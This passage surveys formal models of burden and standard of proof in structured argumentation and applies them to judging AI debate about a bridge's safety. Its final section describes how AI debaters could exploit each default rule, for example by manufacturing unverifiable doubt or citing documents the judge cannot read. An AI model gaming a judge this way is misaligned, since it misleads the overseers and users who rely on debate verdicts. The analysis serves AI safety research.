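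*Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Van Gijzel and Prakken, 2012) sets out the five proof standards of a later version of Carneades. The user chooses the thresholds α, β and γ, and only applicable arguments count.

| Standard | What the statement needs |
|---|---|
| scintilla of evidence | at least one argument for it |
| preponderance of the evidence | an argument for it that outweighs every argument against it |
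| clear and convincing evidence | as above, and that argument must weigh more than α and lead by more than β |
| beyond reasonable doubt | as above, and every argument against it must weigh less than γ |
| dialectical validity | at least one argument for it and none against it |

Their worked example is abstract, but it could concern a tenant who says he paid the rent. "He paid" needs a preponderance of the evidence, and "he did not pay" needs clear and convincing evidence, with α and β both at 0.3. One argument, with weight 0.4, supports "he paid", and three, with weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, support "he did not pay". The 0.9 argument does not count because nobody has supported one of its premises, and the 0.6 argument does not count because its exception holds. "He paid" therefore fails, since 0.4 is less than the remaining 0.5. "He did not pay" also fails, because its lead of 0.1 is smaller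 than β, so neither statement is acceptable.

This result is the same under skeptical and credulous acceptance. Van Gijzel and Prakken translate Carneades into ordinary argumentation frameworks and prove that these never contain a cycle, so each has exactly one complete labelling. The translation splits every argument into two steps, "this argument applies" and "so its conclusion is acceptable". Under the preponderance standard, the first step of an argument attacks the second step of any opposing argument that does not outweigh it. If the two witnesses at the traffic light have equal weight, nothing attacks either first step, so both first steps are *in* and both conclusions are *out*. Carneades therefore rejects both conclusions in a tie, where the grounded labelling would leave both arguments undecided.

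Carneades also distributes burdens through three types of premise. An ordinary premise always needs support, an assumption holds until somebody questions it, and an exception counts only once somebody has given evidence for it. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the need for these types with a plaintiff who claims to have a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. Under Dutch civil law, he must bring evidence for the offer and the acceptance even if the defendant says nothing. If he brings witnesses and the defendant still says nothing, the court must accept his claims.

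The same types apply to questions that a critic can ask about any appeal to an expert, such as whether the expert is reliable. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of how such questions work. In one, asking the question defeats the argument until its proponent answers. In the other, the critic must first support the question with evidence. Carneades lets the designer choose between the theories for each question, by making the expert's reliability an assumption if asking should be enough, or the expert's unreliability an exception if the critic should supply evidence.

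In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor criticise the design of Carneades, which Prakken had helped to create. They argue that in law, a court first decides whether one party must prove a statement or the other must prove its denial, and only the one that must be proved has to meet a standard of proof. Carneades treats burdens and standards as independent and assigns a standard to both the statement and its denial.

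They test Carneades on a plea of self-defence. As in the murder trial described earlier, the defendant only has to produce evidence for the plea, and the prosecution then has to disprove it. Carneades counts a burden of persuasion as met if the statement is acceptable at the end of the dispute. If "self-defence" is acceptable, the model therefore treats the defendant as having met a burden of persuasion that she never had in law. She is still acquitted, so this first complaint is about how the model describes the case rather than its outcome.

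Their other complaint affects the verdict. The user of Carneades enters self-defence as an exception to the argument for punishment, so that the defendant has to produce evidence for it. Suppose she does, the prosecution responds, and neither "self-defence" nor "no self-defence" meets its standard of proof. An exception blocks an argument only if it is acceptable, and self-defence is not, so the argument for punishment succeeds in Carneades despite the reasonable doubt.

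The user can prevent this by rewriting the argument during the case so that "no self-defence" becomes an ordinary premise. Doubt then leads to acquittal, but the prosecution can win only with a positive argument that there was no self-defence. Suppose the defendant's plea rests entirely on one eyewitness, and the prosecution proves that the witness was in another country that day. On Prakken and Sartor's analysis, this should be enough to convict her, because nothing else supports the plea. The rewritten argument would acquit her, because nobody has argued directly that she did not act in self-defence.

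### A rule for which attacks succeed

Prakken and Sartor's own models represent the burden of proof in the conflict between two arguments. The 2007 model is a game like the ones in the previous section. The proponent must answer each opposing argument with one that defeats it and is not defeated in return, while the opponent only has to produce a standoff. Because the roles are fixed, the proponent bears the burden on every point that comes up.

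The game with fixed roles gives the wrong result when the defendant has the burden of proving a defence. Under Dutch and Italian law, a defendant who wants to escape a contract because she was insane when she accepted it has to prove her insanity. Suppose she produces a medical statement, and the plaintiff gives reasons to doubt that it is authentic without proving it a forgery. A court that remains in doubt must find for the plaintiff. In the game with fixed roles he loses, because as the proponent he has to defeat her argument outright. The revised game swaps the roles whenever a player makes a claim which that player has the burden of proving. The defendant becomes the proponent on the question of insanity, and the plaintiff's doubts are then enough to defeat her claim.

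The 2007 model also lets the players argue about who bears the burden. In Prakken and Sartor's reconstruction of the criminal case, the prosecution says that anyone who possesses an archaeological item must prove that it was private property before 1909. Mr L. replies that the presumption of innocence forbids putting this burden on the accused, and that the constitution outranks ordinary law. If neither side can win this argument, the burden for the main claim stays with the plaintiff.

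Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden of proof, which no rule assigns. It falls on whichever party would probably lose if no more evidence were presented, and it can shift between the parties many times during a case. When the evidence is evenly balanced, only the party with the burden of persuasion has a tactical burden. Likewise, a debater who wins ties doesn't need to add new arguments until the opponent is ahead.

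By 2011 nobody had found a way to express the role-switching game as a labelling of an ordinary framework, so Prakken and Sartor instead built the burden of proof into the test that decides whether one argument's attack on another succeeds. The framework contains only the successful attacks, and any of the usual labellings can be applied to it.

The method depends on distinguishing two kinds of burden of persuasion. Failing to meet a default burden leaves the claim unproved without establishing its opposite, while failing to meet an inverted burden establishes the opposite. The party making the main claim normally has a default burden, which also covers whatever that party says to support the claim. The law can place an inverted burden on the other party for a particular point. According to Prakken and Sartor, this happens in some civil cases but never in criminal ones.

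Suppose arguments A and B have contradictory conclusions, and let β be the margin that the standard of proof demands. The margin is zero for a preponderance of the evidence. To find out whether A's attack on B succeeds, one takes the first of these rules that fits:

1. If A's conclusion carries an inverted burden, the attack succeeds only if A's weight is greater than B's weight plus β.
2. If A's conclusion carries a default burden, the attack succeeds unless A weighs less than B.
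3. If A's conclusion carries no burden, the attack succeeds unless A's weight plus β is still less than B's weight.

One then repeats the test with A and B exchanged. If only one attack succeeds, the attacking argument wins. If both succeed, the two arguments attack each other, and the grounded labelling leaves them undecided unless something else resolves the conflict.

Their malpractice case uses a zero margin. A patient injured during an appendix operation argues that such an operation is not risky, so the doctor must have been negligent. The doctor points to her good record. Under Italian law, the doctor bears an inverted burden on "not negligent". The last column shows the outcome if the patient had a default burden on negligence instead.

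| Weight of "negligent" | Weight of "not negligent" | Result with the inverted burden on the doctor | Result with a default burden on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | not negligent | not negligent |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | negligent | negligent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | negligent | undecided |

In the bottom row, rule 1 applies to the doctor's attack, which fails because 0.5 is not greater than 0.5. Rule 3 applies to the patient's attack, which succeeds because 0.5 is not less than 0.5. The patient's argument is therefore *in* and the doctor's is *out*, so the doctor owes compensation. Under the default burden, both attacks succeed, so negligence and compensation are undecided.

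This works only if the rules form an if/else chain, as the words "or else" between them in the paper suggest. If they were plain alternatives, the doctor's argument would fail rule 1 at 0.5 against 0.5 but could still succeed under rule 3. The two arguments would then attack each other, and inverting the burden would make no difference.

For the self-defence case, Prakken and Sartor assume that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a weight above 0.9, and they set the margin at 0.8. The two figures are consistent if the weights of the opposing arguments add up to 1, because a weight of 0.9 then exceeds the opposing weight of 0.1 by 0.8. The prosecution has a default burden on "no self-defence", and the plea of self-defence carries no burden of persuasion.

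| Weight of "self-defence" | Weight of "no self-defence" | Defence's attack | Prosecution's attack | "No self-defence" and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | fails, since 0.85 is less than 0.95 | succeeds | *in* |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | succeeds, since 1.1 is not less than 0.7 | succeeds | undecided |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | succeeds | fails, since 0.4 is less than 0.6 | *out* |

Under this burden of proof, the prosecution needs a lead of more than 0.8 to defeat the plea, while the defence can defeat the prosecution's argument with any lead.

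For the middle row, the paper calls "no self-defence" and punishment "justified", its word for arguments accepted under every labelling. This looks like a misprint for "defensible", its word for arguments neither accepted nor rejected. The paper's earlier analysis of the same example requires "defensible" whenever the prosecution is ahead but not beyond reasonable doubt. If "justified" were correct, the defendant would be convicted on weights of only 0.7 against 0.3.

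With "defensible" restored, punishment is undecided, but the court still has to announce a verdict. A default burden supplies the verdict after the labelling. The prosecution had to get its claim labelled *in* and failed, so the defendant goes free. An inverted burden instead changes the labels themselves.

Prakken and Sartor explain how burdens pass from one claim to another in an extended malpractice case, but they leave a general definition to future research. In the case, the doctor says that the patient's bad circulation made the operation risky, and two sets of medical tests give conflicting results about his circulation. Prakken and Sartor want "risky operation" and "bad circulation" to carry inverted burdens as well, because both support the doctor's claim that she was not negligent. Otherwise a tie between the tests could leave the risk undecided, and therefore negligence too, so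 the inverted burden on negligence would have no effect. They also say that the weights are only shorthand for judgments such as "stronger, but not by enough".

### A second round of labelling

Calegari and Sartor leave the framework alone until it has been labelled. They compute the grounded labelling without any burdens, keep every *in* and *out*, and then look again at the undecided arguments. In this second stage, a rival is an argument for the opposite conclusion, and each argument rests on earlier steps, which are arguments themselves. The rules are:

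- An argument whose conclusion carries the burden is rejected if it faces an unrejected rival that it does not outrank, or if one of its immediate steps is not accepted.
- An argument whose opposite carries the burden is accepted unless a stronger rival is accepted or one of its immediate steps is rejected.
- Where neither conclusion carries a burden, an argument is accepted if its steps are accepted and every rival it does not outrank is rejected. It is rejected if a stronger rival is accepted or a step is rejected. Otherwise it stays undecided.

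The paper lists the two grounds for rejecting a burdened argument as separate bullets without saying whether both are needed. Either must be enough, because one of the paper's examples rejects an argument that has no earlier steps. *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) removes the ambiguity with a single condition. A burdened argument is *out* if any argument that successfully attacks it is *in* or undecided. This covers both grounds, because an attack on an earlier step also counts as an attack on the whole argument.

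In Calegari and Sartor's version of the malpractice case, everyone agrees that the doctor harmed the patient, but nobody can tell whether she followed the medical guidelines. If she did, she was not negligent and is not liable. The grounded labelling accepts that the doctor harmed the patient and leaves everything else undecided, including whether she is liable.

When the burden is on "not negligent", the second stage rejects the doctor's argument for that claim because its rival is undecided. The patient's argument that the doctor was negligent is accepted because the doctor has the burden, even though it rests on the undecided claim that the doctor broke the guidelines. The doctor's argument against liability is also rejected, since it relies on "not negligent". Nothing else blocks liability, so the doctor loses.

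The labels now break the ordinary rules of a complete labelling, because "negligent" is *in* while a successful attack on it, from the claim that she followed the guidelines, is still undecided. One can stop here or go on to a completed labelling. A completion keeps every argument that the second stage accepted or rejected and fills in the rest so that the ordinary rules hold again. For "negligent" to be *in*, "she followed the guidelines" must be *out*, and since only an accepted attacker can make it *out*, "she broke the guidelines" must be *in*. If there are several completions, Calegari and Sartor choose the one that accepts the fewest arguments. The 2021 version has no completion step, and it labels the same case differently again:

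| Claim | Grounded | Second stage (2020) | Completed (2020) | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She followed the guidelines | undecided | undecided | *out* | undecided |
| She broke the guidelines | undecided | undecided | *in* | undecided |
| She was not negligent | undecided | *out* | *out* | *out* |
| She was negligent | undecided | *in* | *in* | undecided |
| She is liable | undecided | *in* | *in* | *in* |

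The doctor loses in all three columns that take account of the burden. The completed labelling also marks as accepted the claim that she broke the guidelines, although no evidence about this has been added since the first stage. Calegari and Sartor present both options without choosing one. The completed labelling is tidier, but anyone who later used it as a record of facts would find a breach of guidelines that rests only on the allocation of the burden. The 2021 version avoids this by making harm sufficient for liability unless the doctor establishes that she was diligent, so the patient never has to establish that the doctor was negligent.

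The versions also differ on self-defence. In Calegari and Sartor's example, a woman has shot and killed a robber in her house. The defence says he was threatening her with a gun, and the prosecution says he was running away. No one disputes that she killed him intentionally. In the 2020 version, the prosecution bears the burden on "no self-defence", and because the evidence conflicts, the second stage rejects that claim. It then accepts that she acted in self-defence and rejects murder. The completed labelling also accepts that the robber was threatening her.

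In the 2020 version, the prosecution's burden is therefore inverted, since failing to prove a claim establishes its opposite. This conflicts with Prakken and Sartor's view that criminal burdens are never inverted and that self-defence should stay undecided in this case. She is acquitted under both models, but only the 2020 version leads to the conclusion that she acted in self-defence.

The 2021 version is closer to Prakken and Sartor here. It places the burden on "murder" itself and rejects that claim because of the unresolved plea, while self-defence stays undecided. But if two arguments directly contradict each other and neither outranks the other, the one that carries the burden cannot attack its rival, which is then accepted. The opposite of a claim that fails to meet its burden is therefore established when the tie is between the two main arguments, but it may stay undecided when the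 doubt comes from an earlier step.

Both parties can carry burdens at once. Suppose the patient has to prove liability and the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent. If we rejected every burdened claim that was still in doubt, both claims would fail. Calegari and Sartor avoid this by applying burdens to earlier steps first. The doctor's claim fails, and so does her argument against liability, which relies on it. Liability is then no longer in doubt when the patient's burden is applied.

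Pisano, Calegari and colleagues (2022), in *Burden of Persuasion in Meta-Argumentation*, show that the result depends on this order. Their model has two levels. Lower-level arguments concern the case, and upper-level arguments concern burdens, such as whether an argument carries a burden and whether it has met it. Each labelling of the upper level represents a set of assumptions about the burdens. The model removes the arguments assumed to have failed, labels the rest, and keeps the result only if it agrees with the assumptions.

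In the malpractice case, two results pass this check: either the doctor fails and the patient succeeds, or both fail. The second result can pass because the model removes the patient's argument once it assumes that the patient has failed, and a removed argument cannot prove the assumption wrong. To recover the inversion of the burden, Pisano and colleagues choose the result that accepts as many burdened arguments as possible.

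The same model can derive a burden from the evidence. A woman says that her employer passed her over for promotion because of her sex, and she shows that men hold every managerial post in the company. Under European anti-discrimination law as they formalise it, such signs place the burden on the employer to prove that there was no discrimination. Suppose the arguments on discrimination itself are balanced. There are then three possibilities to check:

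1. The employer has no burden. This contradicts the accepted argument that he has one.
2. He has a burden and has met it. This contradicts the label of his argument, which is only undecided.
3. He has a burden and has not met it. This agrees with the labels, so his argument is removed and discrimination is accepted.

*A Model for the Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) also allows burdens to be inferred through arguments. *Burden of persuasion: a meta-argumentation approach* (Pisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a software implementation of its two-level approach, which handles inverted burdens.

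The 2020 two-stage labelling breaks down on an argument that defeats itself. Calegari and Sartor give the example in symbols, but a computer log can illustrate it. The first argument is that nobody has tampered with the log. If so, its entries are true. But one entry records an intruder editing the log, so somebody has tampered with it. Suppose the burden of proof is on the claim that nobody has tampered with the log.

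Calegari and Sartor reject the first claim because its rival, the conclusion about tampering, has not been rejected. They reject the middle step because it rests on the first claim, and they leave the conclusion undecided. This labelling has no completion. The first claim can be *out* only if one of its attackers is *in*, and its only attacker is the conclusion. But the conclusion rests on the first claim and contradicts it, so it attacks itself and can never be *in*.

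The problem starts even earlier if one applies the second-stage rules strictly. The rule that rejects the middle step because its premise is rejected also rejects the conclusion, for the same reason. The first claim then has no unrejected rival, so there is no longer a reason to reject it. But if it is accepted, the conclusion is accepted too, which is again a reason to reject the first claim. So no assignment of labels satisfies the rules.

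The 2021 rules do give an answer. The conclusion attacks itself and is undecided. The first claim carries a burden of proof, so an undecided attacker is enough to reject it. The middle step is also undecided, which is odd because its only premise has been rejected. But whoever had to prove that the log was intact has failed, as one would expect.

The two-stage model also has no standards of proof. It ranks arguments but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so it cannot require a larger margin in a criminal trial than in a civil one. *Burdens of persuasion and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2021) addresses burdens and standards together.

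### One debate claim under three allocations

Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether a bridge is safe to reopen. The claimant says that it is and cites a load test. The challenger says that it is not and cites sensor readings that show one of the piers moving. The judge finds the two arguments equally strong and gives each a weight of 0.5. Prakken and Sartor's 2011 rules with a margin of 0.2 then give the following results:

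- **No burden:** rule 3 applies to both debaters. Each attack succeeds, because 0.7 is not less than 0.5, and both "safe" and "unsafe" are undecided.
- **A default burden on the claimant:** rule 2 applies to his attack, which succeeds because his argument is not the weaker one. The challenger's attack succeeds as before, so both claims are undecided again.
- **An inverted burden on the claimant:** rule 1 applies to his attack, which fails because 0.5 is not greater than 0.7. The challenger's attack succeeds, so "safe" is *out* and "unsafe" is *in*.

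With balanced arguments, a default burden produces the same labels as no burden at all. It matters when the judge has to name a winner, because the claimant had to get "safe" labelled *in* and did not. With no burden, the judge has no basis for naming either debater. The allocations also produce different labels when the arguments are slightly uneven:

| Weight of "safe" | Weight of "unsafe" | "Safe" with no burden | "Safe" with a default burden on the claimant | "Safe" with an inverted burden on the claimant |
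|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.35 | *in* | *in* | *in* |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | undecided | undecided | *out* |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | undecided | undecided | *out* |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | undecided | *out* | *out* |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | *out* | *out* | *out* |

Whenever "safe" is *out* in this table, "unsafe" is *in*. At 0.55 against 0.45, the claimant has the stronger argument, but his lead of 0.1 falls short of the margin. Under an inverted burden, any shortfall establishes the opposite claim, in this case that the bridge is unsafe. Combining a high standard of proof with an inverted burden is therefore risky, because it can establish the claim that has less support.

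When the arguments for "safe" and "unsafe" are balanced, neither claim is acceptable in Carneades if both need a preponderance of the evidence. In Calegari and Sartor's model, if the burden is on "safe", the second stage rejects "safe" and accepts "unsafe", as Prakken and Sartor's inverted burden does.

If the debate ends with this one claim, the same debater loses a tie under either a default or an inverted burden. The two burdens differ when another argument builds on the result. Suppose the challenger then argues that the city should demolish the bridge because it is unsafe. Under a default burden, "unsafe" is still undecided, so the case for demolition is undecided too. Under an inverted burden, she can use "unsafe" as an established premise, even though the judge found the evidence for it no stronger than the evidence against it.

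## Does an unresolved objection still count against the claim it attacks?

In the bridge example, the delivery papers were illegible, so the objection about the faulty batch was undecided, and so was the claim that the bridge is safe to reopen. Under the standard rules, an undecided argument always makes the argument it attacks undecided too, unless an accepted argument already defeats the attacked argument.

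The alternative is that an undecided argument cannot defeat anything. Calegari, Riveret and Sartor's 2021 model already applies a similar rule to certain arguments that fail to meet their burden of proof. The proposals below apply the rule to undecided arguments in general, regardless of who has the burden of proof.

### Ambiguity in defeasible logic

Researchers in defeasible logic have long disagreed about this choice. Defeasible logic uses rules that usually hold but have exceptions, such as "birds typically fly", and some rules can take priority over others. A statement is ambiguous if one chain of rules supports it, another supports its denial, and no priority settles the conflict. In logics that propagate ambiguity, whatever depends on the statement can become ambiguous too. In logics that block it, the statement and its denial both count as unproved, and neither can be used to draw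 further conclusions.

Dondio and Longo (2021), in *Weakly Complete Semantics Based on Undecidedness Blocking*, illustrate the difference with four rules in symbols, which could stand for the following:

- One laboratory reports that the steel is sound.
- Another laboratory reports that the steel is faulty.
- If the steel is faulty, the bridge is unsafe.
- The bridge passed its yearly inspection, so it is safe.

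No rule has priority. Under blocking, "the steel is faulty" is unproved, so the third rule never applies and the fourth establishes that the bridge is safe. Under propagation, the ambiguity about the steel makes the bridge's safety ambiguous too, so nothing is established.

The usual argument for blocking comes from criminal trials. *Weakly-admissible Semantics and the Propagation of Ambiguity in Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Dondio, 2019) uses an example in which two witnesses accuse the same man but give conflicting accounts. Dondio thinks a judge would treat the man as innocent. But the grounded labelling leaves his innocence undecided, and every preferred labelling rejects it because each accepts one of the two accounts.

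*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) gives a counterexample to blocking. One piece of evidence suggests that a defendant was responsible, and an equally reliable piece suggests that he was not. The law presumes him not guilty unless his responsibility is proved, so under blocking he is found not guilty, which seems fine. But suppose the law also compensates anyone wrongly accused, and counts anyone who is not guilty as wrongly accused. Under blocking, he then receives compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence against him.

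Propagation doesn't handle the case well either. It leaves his guilt ambiguous, and therefore his entitlement to compensation too, even though the law's default is that people aren't entitled to any. Governatori and Maher solve this by specifying, for each premise of a rule, how it must be proved. The compensation rule can require "not guilty" to be provable under propagation, which it isn't. Compensation itself is then decided under blocking, so the default applies and he gets none.

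Both camps appeal to the harm mistakes can do. *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, suggests propagation when a wrong conclusion would be very harmful, because it draws fewer conclusions. Dondio recommends blocking when the penalty for being wrong outweighs the benefit of being right. They seem to have different mistakes in mind. Blocking keeps a court from using doubtful evidence against the accused, whereas propagation keeps it from drawing any conclusion, including that he is innocent, if there is unrefuted evidence against that conclusion.

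Papers also differ on whether to associate proof beyond reasonable doubt with blocking or propagation. Dondio and Longo apply the standard to the accusation and associate it with blocking, because a court disregards evidence that falls short of it. Governatori and Maher apply it to the acquittal and associate it with propagation, because a "not guilty" verdict reached by blocking is not itself free of reasonable doubt.

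### Two formal definitions

Dondio and Longo (2018) proposed that attacks from doubtful arguments should not be enough to change the status of the argument they attack. In their 2021 paper, they build this into the labelling rules by relaxing the condition for *in* and keeping those for *out* and undecided. An argument in a complete labelling can be *in* only if all its attackers are *out*, but they require only that none of its attackers is *in*.

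An argument with one undecided attacker and no others can therefore be either *in* or undecided. All complete labellings remain possible, and there are new ones in which the doubt stops somewhere along the way. To get a single answer, Dondio and Longo define an "undecidedness-blocking grounded" labelling, called the blocking labelling from here on, which stops the doubt as early as possible:

1. Put two arguments in the same group if a chain of attacks leads from each to the other. An argument outside any cycle forms a group of its own.
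2. Start with the groups that no outside argument attacks, and give each its grounded labelling.
3. Go on to the groups that those groups attack. Label *out* any argument with an outside attacker that is *in*, and ignore attacks from undecided arguments outside the group.
4. Label the rest of the group by the same method, and continue until every group is done.

Every framework has exactly one blocking labelling, and only arguments in cycles can be undecided in it.

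*Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation* (Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, 2020) starts from a narrower problem that Dung left open in 1995. An argument that attacks itself can never be *in*, but under the standard rules it can still prevent other arguments from being accepted. Baumann and colleagues compare such an argument to a zombie and see no reason why anyone should have to answer it.

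In the standard theory, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks itself or another member, and the set attacks each of its attackers. Baumann and colleagues weaken the second requirement. The reduct of a set E is the framework left after removing E and everything E attacks. E is *weakly admissible* if it meets the first requirement and none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct. This definition refers to itself, but the reduct of a non-empty set is always smaller than the original framework, so the test ends if the framework is finite.

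They also need a new notion of defence. E weakly defends a set X if each attacker of X meets one of these conditions:

- E attacks it.
- It is not in E and belongs to no weakly admissible set of the reduct, and X is part of some weakly admissible set of the whole framework.

A weakly complete set is a weakly admissible set that does not weakly defend any larger set containing it. The smallest weakly complete sets are called weakly grounded, and the largest weakly preferred. (Dondio and Longo also use "weakly complete", for any labelling that satisfies their relaxed rules.)

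### Two objections to the same claim

Let r be the claim that the bridge is safe, and let x be the only objection to it. In the first framework, x is a sensor reading that the pier is moving, and y is a reading from another sensor that the pier is still. If either sensor is right, the other must be faulty, so x and y attack each other. In the second framework, x is a claim in a maintenance log that the bridge is unsafe and that no entry in the log can be trusted. Anyone who relies on this entry has to distrust it, so x attacks itself.

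| Rule | Label of r when x and y attack each other | Label of r when x attacks itself |
|---|---|---|
| standard grounded | undecided | undecided |
| standard preferred | *in* under one labelling, *out* under the other | undecided |
| blocking labelling | *in* | *in* |
| weakly grounded | undecided | *in* |
| weakly preferred | *in* under one set, *out* under the other | *in* |

The blocking labelling gives the same result in both cases, because x is undecided in both and r lies outside the cycle.

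Weak admissibility treats the two frameworks differently. In the first, r attacks nothing, so the reduct of {r} contains x and y. In that reduct {x} is weakly admissible, because x attacks its only attacker. Since x also attacks r, {r} is not weakly admissible, and r can be accepted only together with y. The empty set does not weakly defend r or either sensor reading, so the empty set is weakly grounded and everything stays undecided. In the second framework, the reduct of {r} contains only the log entry, which attacks itself and so belongs to no weakly admissible set. {r} is therefore weakly admissible. The empty set weakly defends r, so the only weakly complete set is {r}.

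The two proposals give different results because Dondio and Longo consider only whether the objection is undecided, while Baumann and colleagues consider whether anyone could consistently accept it. A person can believe the first sensor and reject the second, but nobody can consistently believe the log entry.

Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre, in *A Principle-Based Analysis of Weakly Admissible Semantics*, use the same pair of graphs to prove that, under the weakly grounded semantics, the labels of an argument's attackers do not determine its own label. A judge in an AI debate who reports that an objection is undecided would therefore also have to say whether it could reasonably be accepted before anyone could apply this rule.

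Dauphin and colleagues define two variants. The "qualified" variant treats every undecided attacker from another group as if it were *out*. The "semi-qualified" variant does so only if no other labelling marks that attacker *in*. With complete labellings, the qualified variant accepts r when the sensors are in dispute, and the semi-qualified variant leaves r undecided.

Dondio and Longo also found a weakness in weak admissibility. Suppose a and b attack each other, and b also attacks one argument in a separate ring of three. Without the ring, a weakly complete set can leave a and b undecided. With the ring, every weakly complete set must accept either a or b, even though nothing in the ring attacks either of them. In a debate, someone could force a choice on an unsettled point by adding arguments that have no bearing on it. They prove that their relaxed rules and the blocking labelling avoid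 this problem.

Later work compares and extends these proposals. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) proves that in a finite framework every weakly admissible set is part of a weakly complete extension. If "weakly complete" has Dondio and Longo's meaning there, their relaxed rules allow at least as much as weak admissibility does. *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa* (2025) compares weak admissibility with cogency, an earlier and stricter way to discount self-attacking arguments. Blümel, König and Ulbricht (2024) address the same problem for arguments built from explicit assumptions.

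### Contradictory alibis

Blocking helped the man with two contradictory accusers, but it does not always favour the accused. In the burglary example, the Leeds and York alibis attack each other, and both attack the neighbour's sighting. The sighting attacks the claim that the defendant was not involved.

| Rule | The two alibis | The neighbour's sighting | "He was not involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
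| standard grounded | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| blocking labelling | undecided | *in* | *out* |
| weakly grounded | undecided | undecided | *in* |

Blocking and weak admissibility give different answers on whether the defendant was involved. Under blocking, the alibis are undecided and so cannot defeat the sighting, which then defeats his denial. The sighting already failed the credulous test because nobody can consistently accept it. Under weak admissibility, it therefore cannot defeat his denial, so the denial stands.

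So the presumption of innocence is not a good reason to block doubt everywhere, because blocking helps whichever argument the doubtful ones attack. In the first case they attacked the man's innocence, but here they attack the evidence against him.

### Stopping the doubt at the leaf or at the root

In a debate tree, doubt starts at a leaf that the judge cannot settle. If it spreads up the tree, a single such leaf can leave a sound claim undecided. A claimant who has conclusively answered 99 objections and left one in doubt then gets the same label as a claimant who has left all 100 in doubt. The remaining objection might concern an inspection record that burned years ago, so neither debater can ever produce evidence about it.

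If doubt is blocked from passing from an unresolved objection to the claim it attacks, even a serious objection can have no effect. Suppose an engineer has good reason to suspect a crack in a bridge pier but cannot reach it to check. The judge thinks the crack is 80% likely, which falls short of the standard of proof. The bridge then counts as safe, just as it would if nobody had mentioned a crack.

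Where the doubt is blocked also matters. The steel branch of the bridge tree, taken alone, has three levels: the claim that the bridge is safe, the challenger's objection about the faulty batch, and the claimant's undecided reply, which rests on the illegible delivery papers.

| Where the doubt stops | Reply | Objection | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| at the leaf | undecided | *in* | *out* |
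| at the root | undecided | undecided | *in* |

If the doubt stops at the leaf, the undecided reply cannot defeat the objection, so the objection succeeds and the claim fails. If the doubt spreads to the objection, the objection cannot defeat the claim, so the claim succeeds. Dondio and Longo give an example with the same structure, in which the doubt comes from a self-attacking argument. Their relaxed rules allow both outcomes, and the blocking labelling is the one where the doubt stops earlier.

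Suppose the judge cannot settle the last statement in a single line of argument. Stopping the doubt at the leaf means that whoever made that statement loses. The claim is then *in* if the statement is the challenger's objection, *out* if it is the claimant's reply, and *in* again if it is the challenger's answer to that reply. A length limit can therefore determine the winner by determining who speaks last. Stopping the doubt at the root gives the same result at every depth. The claim succeeds if the rule there gives an undecided objection no force, and fails if the rule requires the claimant to remove all doubt.

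The result also depends on how the framework represents the judge's doubt. The table assumes that the reply and its denial attack each other. The other method described earlier adds a self-attacking argument that attacks the doubtful leaf, but that argument has no effect under either the blocking labelling or weak admissibility. The leaf would be *in*, the objection would fail, and the bridge would count as safe based on papers that nobody can read. A designer who adopts either proposal therefore has to record the doubt some other way.

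A debate system could also follow Governatori and Maher and choose how to treat doubt separately for each use of a claim. The city might reopen the bridge if no objection to its safety has been proved, but cancel next year's inspection only if every objection has been refuted. The illegible delivery papers leave an objection neither proved nor refuted, so the city would reopen the bridge and keep the inspection.

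## Which debater should lose when the claim stays undecided?

When a claim about the bridge stays undecided, the city has to decide whether to rely on it, the judge has to decide which debater lost, and whoever runs the training has to decide what reward each debater gets. The original debate game settles all three at once, because the verdict is the reward and people use the winning answer.

However, the city's decision about whether to rely on the claim can differ from the judge's decision about who loses. Suppose the claimant has produced every surviving document about the steel, but the one that would settle the question burned years ago. The city may reasonably keep the bridge closed, but the claimant has done nothing wrong, and the judge could call the debate a draw. Abram Demski (2020) also points out in *How should AI debate be judged?* that a debater caught in a lie may still be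 defending the right answer. A judge could make that debater lose while the city goes on relying on the answer.

The decisions can also come at different times. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a scheme in which human judgements help determine the winner during training. Once the system is in use, nobody judges. One debater proposes an answer, and the user trusts it unless the other debater, the challenger, points out a flaw. Neither debater loses at that stage, so the training verdicts matter only through the habits the debaters learned from them. A challenger that won every undecided debate in training has probably learned to object to everything, so the user will rarely get an answer to rely on.

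### Five default rules and how to exploit them

A default rule determines what happens to the debaters when the judge cannot settle the claim. Each rule gives the weaker side, the debater who would probably lose if the judge could settle the claim, a different way to avoid losing.

**The claimant loses.** *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if he is convinced that the property is profitable. If A says nothing, B wins without speaking. Wigmore adds that B is not entirely safe, because B cannot tell how little it might take to persuade M.

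In an AI debate, a weak challenger would therefore try to create doubt. She might suggest that somebody forged the inspection records, which the judge cannot check. A weak claimant would switch to a narrower claim, such as "no inspector has reported a crack", which he can prove but which is less useful to the city. The rule also discourages true claims that take a long time to prove.

If the challenger loses when the claim stays undecided, a claimant with a weak case benefits from keeping the judge in doubt. He can cite documents that the judge cannot open, or give no reasons at all, and then point out that nobody has proved him wrong. Logicians call this an argument from ignorance.

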